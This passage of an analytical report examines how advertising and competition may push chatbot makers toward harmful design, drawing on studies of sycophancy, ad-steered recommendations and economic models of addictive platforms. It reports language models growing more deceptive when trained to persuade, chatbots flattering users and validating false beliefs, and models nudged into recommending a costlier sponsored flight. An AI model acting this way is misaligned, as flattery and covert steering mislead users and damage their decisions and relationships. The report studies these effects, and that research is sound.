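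Investors can reward usage that makes no money yet if they expect the company to find a way to charge for it later. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI issued a "code red" that directed its resources towards improving ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that Altman told employees the company would postpone advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Putting off new revenue to improve its main product suggests that OpenAI cared a great deal about keeping its users. We can't tell from the order whether that pressure made the design better or worse for them, because a faster and more accurate chatbot also keeps users.

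OpenAI released GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025, nearly nine months before it announced that it would carry ads. Advertising revenue therefore can't have motivated the update, though hopes of future advertising might have.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, and began testing them in the United States on February 9 with logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

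ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The ads now run in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, though The Information gives 83. Deda's company, SE Ranking, ran 50,006 shopping-type prompts in the United States and found ads on about a quarter of them. About one in seven of the ads was for the wrong topic.

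Google is moving in the same direction from its search business. It already sold ads around its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and began showing them on follow-up questions in the United States. Ads on follow-up questions tie revenue to the length of a conversation, unlike a single ad beside a search result.

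The Gemini app will probably carry ads next. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind job listing that revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations, though plans in a job listing may not lead to a product. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business.

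The table combines these reports with the official positions that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026, which are the basis for the last four rows.

| Service | Advertising | What the company says about answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the Free and Go plans | Ads are labelled, separate and don't influence answers |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | AI Mode ads carry clear labels |
| Gemini app | Planned, judging by the job listing | No ad policy documented by May |
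| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | Ads are separate from the answer |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but chats may shape ads on Meta's other apps | No advertiser ranking disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings and checkout | Sellers can't pay to appear in listings |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links or product placements |

The head of the advertising firm Criteo expects many AI platforms to adopt ads eventually, according to Digital Journal's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the table suggests he is right that platforms are moving toward ads.

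OpenAI has the most detailed public rules on ads. Advertisers can see total views and clicks but never chats. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, and it bars ads near health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company's guardrails assess each conversation to help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable moments.

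ChatGPT's ad system uses information from the conversation to select ads. Before the ad auction, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI promises that no information flows from the ads back into the conversation.

OpenAI also pledges in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The pledge covers how long people use ChatGPT, but not how often. OpenAI could therefore pursue the 5% rise in daily users that its late-2025 memo called for without breaking this pledge. For emotional dependence, daily return may be a more worrying measure than time spent.

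The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* urges readers to be as sceptical of these promises as of the ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Altman has already changed his mind once, and expects Anthropic's ad-free period to end too. These are inferences from how technology companies have behaved before, and they don't show that an advertiser has altered a chatbot's answer.

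Selling space inside a chatbot's generated text would be easy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an operator's instructions gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Most of them recommended it. In twelve models, a short request from the user undid the effect, but few people would know to make it. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly admits to selling such space, and they cite research in which people often failed to notice ads woven into an answer. A breach would therefore be hard to spot, and in the repeated version of the game, firms keep holding back only if they can spot each other's breaches.

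### When extra rivals make things worse

Maurice Stucke, an American competition law scholar, argues that competition already leads online firms to invade users' privacy more than any of them would choose alone. His evidence comes mostly from social media and web advertising. In *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he accepts that competition usually improves quality, and that it can improve privacy when firms profit by serving their users. It becomes "toxic" when profit depends on exploiting them. Behavioural advertising, which targets people using data about what they do, earns more than contextual advertising, which only matches the page they are reading. Stucke cites a UK competition authority figure that a firm loses around 70% of its revenue if it gives up behavioural ads while its competitors keep them.

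He concludes from this that another TikTok would be one more company trying to capture people's attention and data, so governments can't rely on competition law to repair the damage. He wants privacy rules first and competition afterwards. He expects AI to speed up the capture of attention and data, and reports that Meta's AI tools raised time spent by 8% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram.

The argument is strongest on data collection, where users rarely see what they are giving up and so can't reward the firm that takes less. It is weaker when Stucke applies it to chatbots. One of his examples is the flattering GPT-4o update, which came before ChatGPT carried ads, so something other than ad revenue would have had to reward engagement.

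Physicians writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* have made a similar argument about companion-like AI, meaning chatbots that simulate emotional support, friendship or intimacy. A company competing for users needs them to come back, while a doctor would often want the same people to depend on the chatbot less. The physicians doubt that companies under this pressure will put users' health first, and they want outside regulation. Attachment fits the two-firm game fairly well because it keeps customers and can also harm them. But the physicians know more about the harm than about the revenue, and applying the game requires evidence of both.

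### El and Zou's experiment

El and Zou (2025) simulated competitive pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over an audience, and measured whether the models became less honest. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everybody worse off.

The experiments used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

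Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message, and the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

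The best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% increase in sales, with a 5.7% rise in deception, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise in deception, with a 5.9% increase in sales. The 6.3% means that the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand.

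The headline election result combines figures from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language are Qwen's. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. Engagement rose by 7.5%, while the share of posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose by 16.3%.

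Across both models and five kinds of bad behaviour, nine of the ten combinations got worse. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% of posts to 5.53% with text feedback, even as its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches fit the theory poorly for a different reason, which is that the added dishonesty seems to have brought almost no benefit. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, but the pitches won almost no extra sales (0.08%).

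When El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and location, the gains in persuasion remained, but much of the harm disappeared. Misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

GPT-4o did the scoring. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 checked examples for four of the five behaviours and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. It counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, which catches invented death tolls but misses lies without numbers.

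El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. People picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the simulated audience was a fair guide to what persuades people, at least about electronics. However, the 925 choices came from only 38 people, and the statistical test treated each choice as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. No one tested whether people would choose the deceptive pitches in particular.

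The experiment shows that rewarding models for winning can make some of them less honest, even when they are instructed to be truthful. But the simulated customers can't return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or sue, so the simulation has no equivalent of the penalty in the two-firm game. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might catch and punish fabrications. The models tested, with 8 billion parameters, are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which go through much more safety training, and we can't tell from the results whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

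El and Zou's experiment is weaker evidence about competition than their paper's title suggests. During training, the rivals were two drafts by the same model, so a monopolist that tuned its chatbot on customers' approval could run the same procedure and get the same result. El and Zou did not vary the number of rivals or how much a company loses by coming second, so their experiment can't show whether competition matters.

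The researchers ran into one safeguard when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service for developers. The service rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Pressures in the other direction

Companies also have selfish reasons to be safe. OpenAI promises to put trust ahead of revenue because people who distrust a chatbot won't bring it their important questions, and Anthropic presents its refusal of ads as a reason to trust Claude. Concern for reputation works best at preventing failures that users notice and dislike. OpenAI's early figures on ads showed no loss of trust and few people dismissing the ads, and Forrester expects only 6% to switch to a paid plan to avoid them. Perhaps OpenAI has been careful enough to deserve this mild reaction, but the reaction also means that users would not have done much to restrain a less careful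 company.

Business customers are harder to charm than consumers, and a bank has staff who check an AI agent's work. Companies often build consumer and business products on the same underlying models, so some of the care they take for a bank will also benefit a teenager using the consumer app. But a company can set memory, tone and follow-up questions separately for that app, so the same care may not extend to those features.

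Even advertisers put some pressure on companies to make chatbots safer, because few brands want to appear beside a conversation about suicide. OpenAI is developing "brand suitability" tests with outside firms for this reason. But removing the ad from a dangerous conversation is much cheaper than making the conversation safe, and it satisfies the advertiser just as well.

The fear of being sued is another pressure, and the closest to the penalty in the game. Its strength depends on how much a company expects to pay, so a large verdict that few victims win may deter less than a small fine that is always imposed. All these pressures lower the 7 or raise the 2, but nobody has measured whether they do so by enough for chatbots.

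### The race as an excuse

A company that blames competition may be excusing its own choice. In the game, exploiting is more profitable, but the restrained company still earns 2 and stays in business. The outcome is inevitable only if a company must always take the more profitable option, and a court or a customer has no reason to accept that.

Companies facing the same competition have made different choices. Anthropic turned down the advertising that OpenAI took up. While competing with Google, OpenAI called ads a last resort, then planned, postponed and launched them. Companies also help create the pressure they complain about. If OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, as the Raine family alleges, it added to the pressure on Google.

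The game offers a rough check on whether a company that blames competition is sincere. A company that wants to restrain itself but can't afford to do it alone should welcome a rule that binds everyone, because it would earn 5 instead of 3. If it blames competition when it launches a product and then fights every such rule, it probably wants the 7 it could earn if only its competitors held back. Opposing one rule proves little, since that rule may be badly drafted.

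The excuse is more convincing from a small company. If running a chatbot costs more than the restrained company takes in, that 2 is a loss, and the company closes or sells itself to a competitor. The market can then fill up with exploiting firms without any founder changing their mind, because the restrained firms have gone. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and income from subscriptions, businesses and developers, so it has far more room to accept a lower profit than a start-up on its last round of funding.

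## Do users reward chatbots for flattering them?

In the two-firm game, exploiting users is profitable only if users move towards the product that exploits them. Several research teams tested whether flattery draws users in this way in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. A team writing in *Science* found that people prefer a sycophantic chatbot and are more inclined to return to it, while two economists found that people slightly prefer the less sycophantic of two chatbots. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team compared the sycophantic chatbot with.

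### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. Among the replies that took a clear position, they counted those that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

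That figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human approval rate was 0%, and a relative increase over zero can't be calculated. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

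The team then registered its analysis plans and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Its sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

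After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the other. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one.

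People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone probably won't fix it.

Their experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because they compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. They included no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may have just disliked being told off, in which case a chatbot that took no side might have pleased them as much as the flattering one. People may also say they would return to a chatbot and then not do so.

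*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, included the missing neutral version. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that challenged them and one that stayed impartial. The researchers had to run the impartial version's replies through the model again to remove leftover validation.

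When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So most participants preferred flattery to both neutrality and criticism, at least for personal problems. But 45.4% chose one of the other two versions, enough for a company to build a business on.

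### Economic choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared what people do after talking to a chatbot with what they do after talking to nobody. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or what tax someone owed. Most of the tasks involved real money.

For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided right away or first chatted for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

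The researchers measured sycophancy mainly by the share of a chatbot's arguments that supported the user's initial leaning. In an average conversation, that share was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic version.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes everyone further the way they already leaned, the two groups' final choices move apart. They measured this gap in standard deviations, which are based on how widely people's choices on a task vary, to put dollars given away and hours spent training horses on the same scale. Without a chat, the two groups ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though it mostly told people what they wanted to hear. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would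 widen.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. On tasks with a right answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, so it clearly helped them. But there is no agreed right amount of money to give a stranger, so two people who move towards the middle may not be choosing any better.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra flattery therefore did influence people, by cancelling most of the advice's effect.

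After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, which gave people a small reason to answer honestly. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. These differences are tiny. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, a difference nearly four times as large as the one from added flattery.

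Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but there was no significant upward trend after 2024. This is useful evidence about the industry, but it covers only first replies to questions about economic tasks, not how models behave after hundreds of messages from someone in distress. The Stanford study of language models' weaknesses, by contrast, found that the tendency to agree with users had grown worse, so the trend may depend on the test.

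### How both results can be true

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot provides, but did not offer anyone a less sycophantic one. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot more candid needs to know how users would respond to less sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with two more sycophantic versions and an "objective" version, which they instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions.

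Participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary chatbot on average, both for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and for trust (3.73 versus 4.26). They also found it less respectful. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, so users penalised a chatbot for being less agreeable than usual but did not reward it for being more agreeable.

| Study | Subject of the chats | Versions compared | What people preferred |
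|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Affirming, disapproving | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Affirming, neutral, challenging | Affirming |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Objective, ordinary, two more sycophantic | Any version except the objective one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic tasks | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary, by a small margin |

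The simplest reading of the evidence is that users' approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off or dips slightly. This pattern combines results from different subjects and models, and nobody has yet tested the full range in one experiment.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who is paid a bonus for estimating a tax bill accurately has a reason to want the right answer. When people describe a row with their sister, however, their self-image is at stake, and there is no answer key to show that the chatbot was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in conflicts between people and in politics.

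They suggest that users expect chatbots to be biased in their favour and adjust for it. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less, as this theory predicts. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Perhaps people can discount flattery about a savings decision and still believe it when it concerns their own conduct.

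The small incentive in the economists' experiment is better than none, but it probably doesn't explain much of the difference. A 1% chance of getting a different chatbot for a few minutes has much lower stakes than deciding whether to keep paying for one, and none of these studies measured that decision.

These studies also mostly measured reactions within minutes. The exception is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

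They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people using the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. These effects are small, and the researchers deliberately chose situations in which validation might be unwise. The trial also can't show whether flattery keeps customers, because participants received a bonus for completing every session.

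Averages can hide a minority with much stronger preferences. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, and one reported screaming inside after every reply. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. People who post about a chatbot on social media aren't typical users, so these accounts can show that both reactions exist but not how common each is.

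That minority could matter a great deal to a company that earns money from frequent use, because a few users who respond to flattery by writing thousands more messages could raise total usage even if the average user is indifferent. In the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, chats tended to continue longer after the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Naveed and Fain's participants, by contrast, exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the flattering ones.

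### What the ratings reward

Users' preferences can also push a chatbot towards agreement before it reaches the market, through the human ratings that developers use in training.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pressure in three public collections of human ratings. An automated grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

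Much of this preference was for agreement with people who were right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Raters who prefer a chatbot that confirms correct facts aren't asking for sycophancy, but a model trained on their choices could still learn to agree more in general.

When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters were choosing between answers to their own questions. The Community Alignment project set out to collect diverse values, which may have made its raters more reflective. The Chatbot Arena result fits the experiments quite well, because mistaken claims about relationships are similar to the disputes that Cheng and colleagues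 used.

The three automated graders the team tried agreed on which of two answers was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of cases, though their overall results pointed in the same direction. The researchers also did not train models on the human ratings, so they can't say how much flattery even a small gap would produce.

Researchers have found sources of flattery that don't depend on users' choices. Developers increasingly use a second AI model to grade answers during training, and its instructions can accidentally reward agreement. One set of instructions meant to encourage "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Training a small model on 20 such sets, each emphasising a value likely to encourage flattery, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 3 percentage points compared with instructions emphasising the opposite values. In a separate test of 14 models,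 putting a short profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so companies have considerable room to reduce the problem through design.

Ratings from ordinary use look more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual.

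Some users regretted following Claude's advice. People who had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives wrote things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude validated kept believing them. A rating given right after a reply can't capture later regret, and some misled users may never feel any.

### The amount of flattery users like best

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces aren't pushing towards greater sycophancy, and suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. This doesn't show that the market is harmless. If competition for users had already pushed flattery to the most popular level, companies would have no reason to raise it further, and we would expect the same flat trend.

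As an invented example, suppose flattery runs from 0 to 10, users like 6 best, and harm begins at 3. A company at 6 would lose users by moving to either 8 or 3, so it stays at 6 and the harm continues. In the two-firm game, exploiting means staying at 6 and restraint means dropping to 3. A monopolist might also choose 6, because satisfied customers will pay more.

Some evidence suggests that the popular level of sycophancy does harm. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's ordinary chatbot ended up with the correct answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the objective version that people liked less. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends when they used a chatbot about as sycophantic as those on the market. Part of that harm falls on the friend or partner who never gets an apology and has no say in which chatbot the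 user chooses.

There is weaker evidence that people are worse off with an ordinary chatbot than with none. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, and in the economists' experiment the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy. Even if an ordinary chatbot is better than none, it could still do more harm than a more candid one.

Users may object more to how a chatbot disagrees than to the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both at once, so their results can't separate the two effects. If a company could make a chatbot that corrected people without seeming disrespectful, it might reduce the harm without losing users, and the conflict between safety and popularity would be partly a design problem.

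### The missing field data

The most informative evidence would come from a company that randomly assigned its users to less sycophantic, ordinary and more sycophantic versions of the same model for at least six months. The versions should be equally accurate and polite, so that a preference for accuracy or politeness isn't mistaken for a preference for flattery. The company would need to track who cancelled, who used the chatbot less and who moved to a rival. A loss of users to rivals would support the two-firm game much more directly than a high rating does.

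Companies already run shorter tests of this kind. Return visits, which measure what people do and not only what they say, favoured OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. But the update changed several things at once, so people may have returned for reasons other than flattery. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Publishing those long-term results would help outsiders see whether the model users rate highest immediately is also the one they are most satisfied with after six months.

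Researchers would have to break the results down by subject and type of user, because an average could combine office workers who find praise tiresome with lonely people who depend on it. They would also need to track users' relationships, decisions and health. If users stayed with the less sycophantic version and did better, companies could make their chatbots more candid without waiting for their rivals. If the people most at risk of harm left, the product would be safer but would no longer reach them.

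## Would more competition, or less, make these products safer?

Less competition may make it easier for a company to offer a candid chatbot, if candid chatbots lose users to flattering ones. The more familiar argument is that competition improves products, because companies let them deteriorate when customers can't easily leave. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether users can recognise a harmful product and whether they can leave it.

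### The case against monopoly

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that there would be more "bad stuff" on its platforms. In *Digital Platform Safety and The Problem of Variable Costs*, O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025) argue that if Coca-Cola fired everyone who tests its drinks, its customers would switch to Pepsi. Facebook's users, they argue, have no comparable alternative, so they must accept a worse service or do without.

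Suppose a safety improvement is worth $5 to each user and costs the company $2 per user. A company with strong rivals makes the improvement, because otherwise a rival will make it and take its customers. A monopolist that charges for its product may make it too, and raise the price by $4. But a monopolist with a free service has no price to raise, and its users stay as long as the worse version is better than nothing, so it skips the improvement and saves $2 per user.

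O’Grady and Scott Morton expect the shortfall to be greatest where safety depends on human staff. A better filter costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for a billion, but the cost of human moderators grows with the number of users. Dominant platforms therefore prefer automated measures and may steer regulators towards them, even when those measures don't make the service safe enough. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Retraining a model to stop endorsing delusions is largely a one-off cost, which the biggest company can spread over the most users. Paying trained staff to respond when a conversation suggests a crisis costs more as the number of conversations grows, so a dominant chatbot company would be most likely to economise on staff.

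More rivals would solve only part of this problem. Besides being unable to leave, users can't easily judge how safe a platform is, since they can't compare their mental health with what it would have been on a gentler service. Spending heavily on safety therefore won't win a company customers, however many rivals it has. O'Grady and Scott Morton propose a regulator that sets minimum standards, as governments did with seat belts. They are writing about search engines, online shops and social networks, so how hard it is for chatbot users to leave is a separate question.

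### Competition for attention

Competition can give companies that earn money from people's time a reason to degrade their products that a monopolist lacks. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model this in *Addictive Platforms* for services such as social media and online games. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be. A user then decides which platforms to join and how to divide a limited amount of attention among them. Addictive features make a platform less worthwhile to join, but they make each extra minute on it more tempting once the user has joined. The platforms are free and earn more when they get more attention.

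If the user has little time to spare, a monopolist gains nothing from addictive features, because it already gets all of that time. But two competing platforms can each gain by using such features to take time from the other, so both become more addictive and the user ends up worse off than under monopoly.

The result reverses when the user has plenty of time. A monopolist then makes its service as addictive as it can without driving the user away. With two platforms, a user who quits one can still use the other, so each has to remain worth joining.

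Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a user who gets a benefit of 1 − e^(d − a) from a platform, where a is the attention spent there and d is its addictiveness. Each unit of attention costs the user 0.5. Solving the example for two amounts of available attention gives these results:

| Attention available | Market | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Monopoly | 0 | 0.15 |
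| 0.6 | Two platforms | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | Monopoly | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two platforms | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competing platforms add so many of them that all the platforms would earn more under a common cap. This is the same problem as in the two-firm game, except that here the firms compete for users' time.

Competition has this bad effect only if people use several platforms. If each user could join just one, the economic model predicts that platforms would compete to be the one worth joining, and addictiveness would fall to zero. It would also fall to zero if platforms charged a flat price, because extra time would earn them nothing. The flat-price result seems too optimistic for chatbot subscriptions, because the model leaves out the attachment that can keep people subscribed.

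The model also fits flattery poorly. Its users know which platforms are addictive and are less willing to join them, but people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies as better. Ichihashi and Kim do consider features that both attract people and hold their attention, and they find that competition produces more of them. They count this as an improvement because users in their model like only what is good for them, but more flattery would be bad for users.

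### A dominant firm and users who overlook the harm

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone sees the harm. Its model has two social media platforms, an incumbent and an entrant. Each chooses how much harmful content to show, meaning content that holds people's attention but leaves them worse off. Some users, called rational, take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while the rest, called naive, ignore it. The incumbent has an advantage, such as better data, so everyone prefers it when both platforms are equally harmful. Each user joins at most one platform, and platforms earn more when their users spend more time on them.

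The incumbent can show as much harmful content as possible, which gets the most time from naive users but drives rational users away. Or it can moderate content, which keeps everyone but gets less time from each person.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rival affects this choice. Maximal harm yields 10 units of engagement per user but keeps only the naive users. A monopolist can keep everybody by moderating to 6 units per user, the most harmful level that rational users will accept when their only alternative is no platform. An incumbent with a rival has to moderate further, to 4 units, because the rival could offer rational users a harmless feed.

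If r is the share of users who are rational, a company that chooses maximal harm earns 10 × (1 − r) per user, averaged over all users. The monopolist therefore moderates the harm when r is above 40%, but the incumbent with a rival does so only when r is above 60%.

| Rational users | Maximal harm earns | Monopolist (moderating earns 6) | Incumbent with a rival (moderating earns 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
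| 30% | 7 | Maximal harm | Maximal harm |
| 50% | 5 | Moderates | Maximal harm |
| 70% | 3 | Moderates | Moderates further |

When half the users are rational, competition makes the leading product more harmful. A monopolist moderates its feed because doing so yields a payoff of 6 rather than 5. An incumbent with a rival would get only 4 by moderating, so it chooses the more harmful feed, which yields 5, and leaves the rational half to the entrant. When 70% are rational, competition helps because everyone gets a milder feed, which yields 4, instead of the one that yields 6. When 30% are rational, the incumbent makes the same choice with or without a rival.

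The example leaves out the full model's mixed strategies, in which firms randomise between designs when the share of rational users is in the middle range. Banchio and colleagues prove that users are better off under monopoly when that share is just above the lower threshold, but not throughout the middle range.

Regulators sometimes try to weaken a dominant firm, for instance by making it easier for users to take their data elsewhere. In this model, such measures can't help users when few of them are rational. When 30% are rational, the incumbent earns 7 from naive users no matter how good the entrant is. The entrant serves the rational users, who have no other acceptable option, so its product only has to be slightly better for them than using no product. If the entrant improves its product, it can add more harmful content without losing them.

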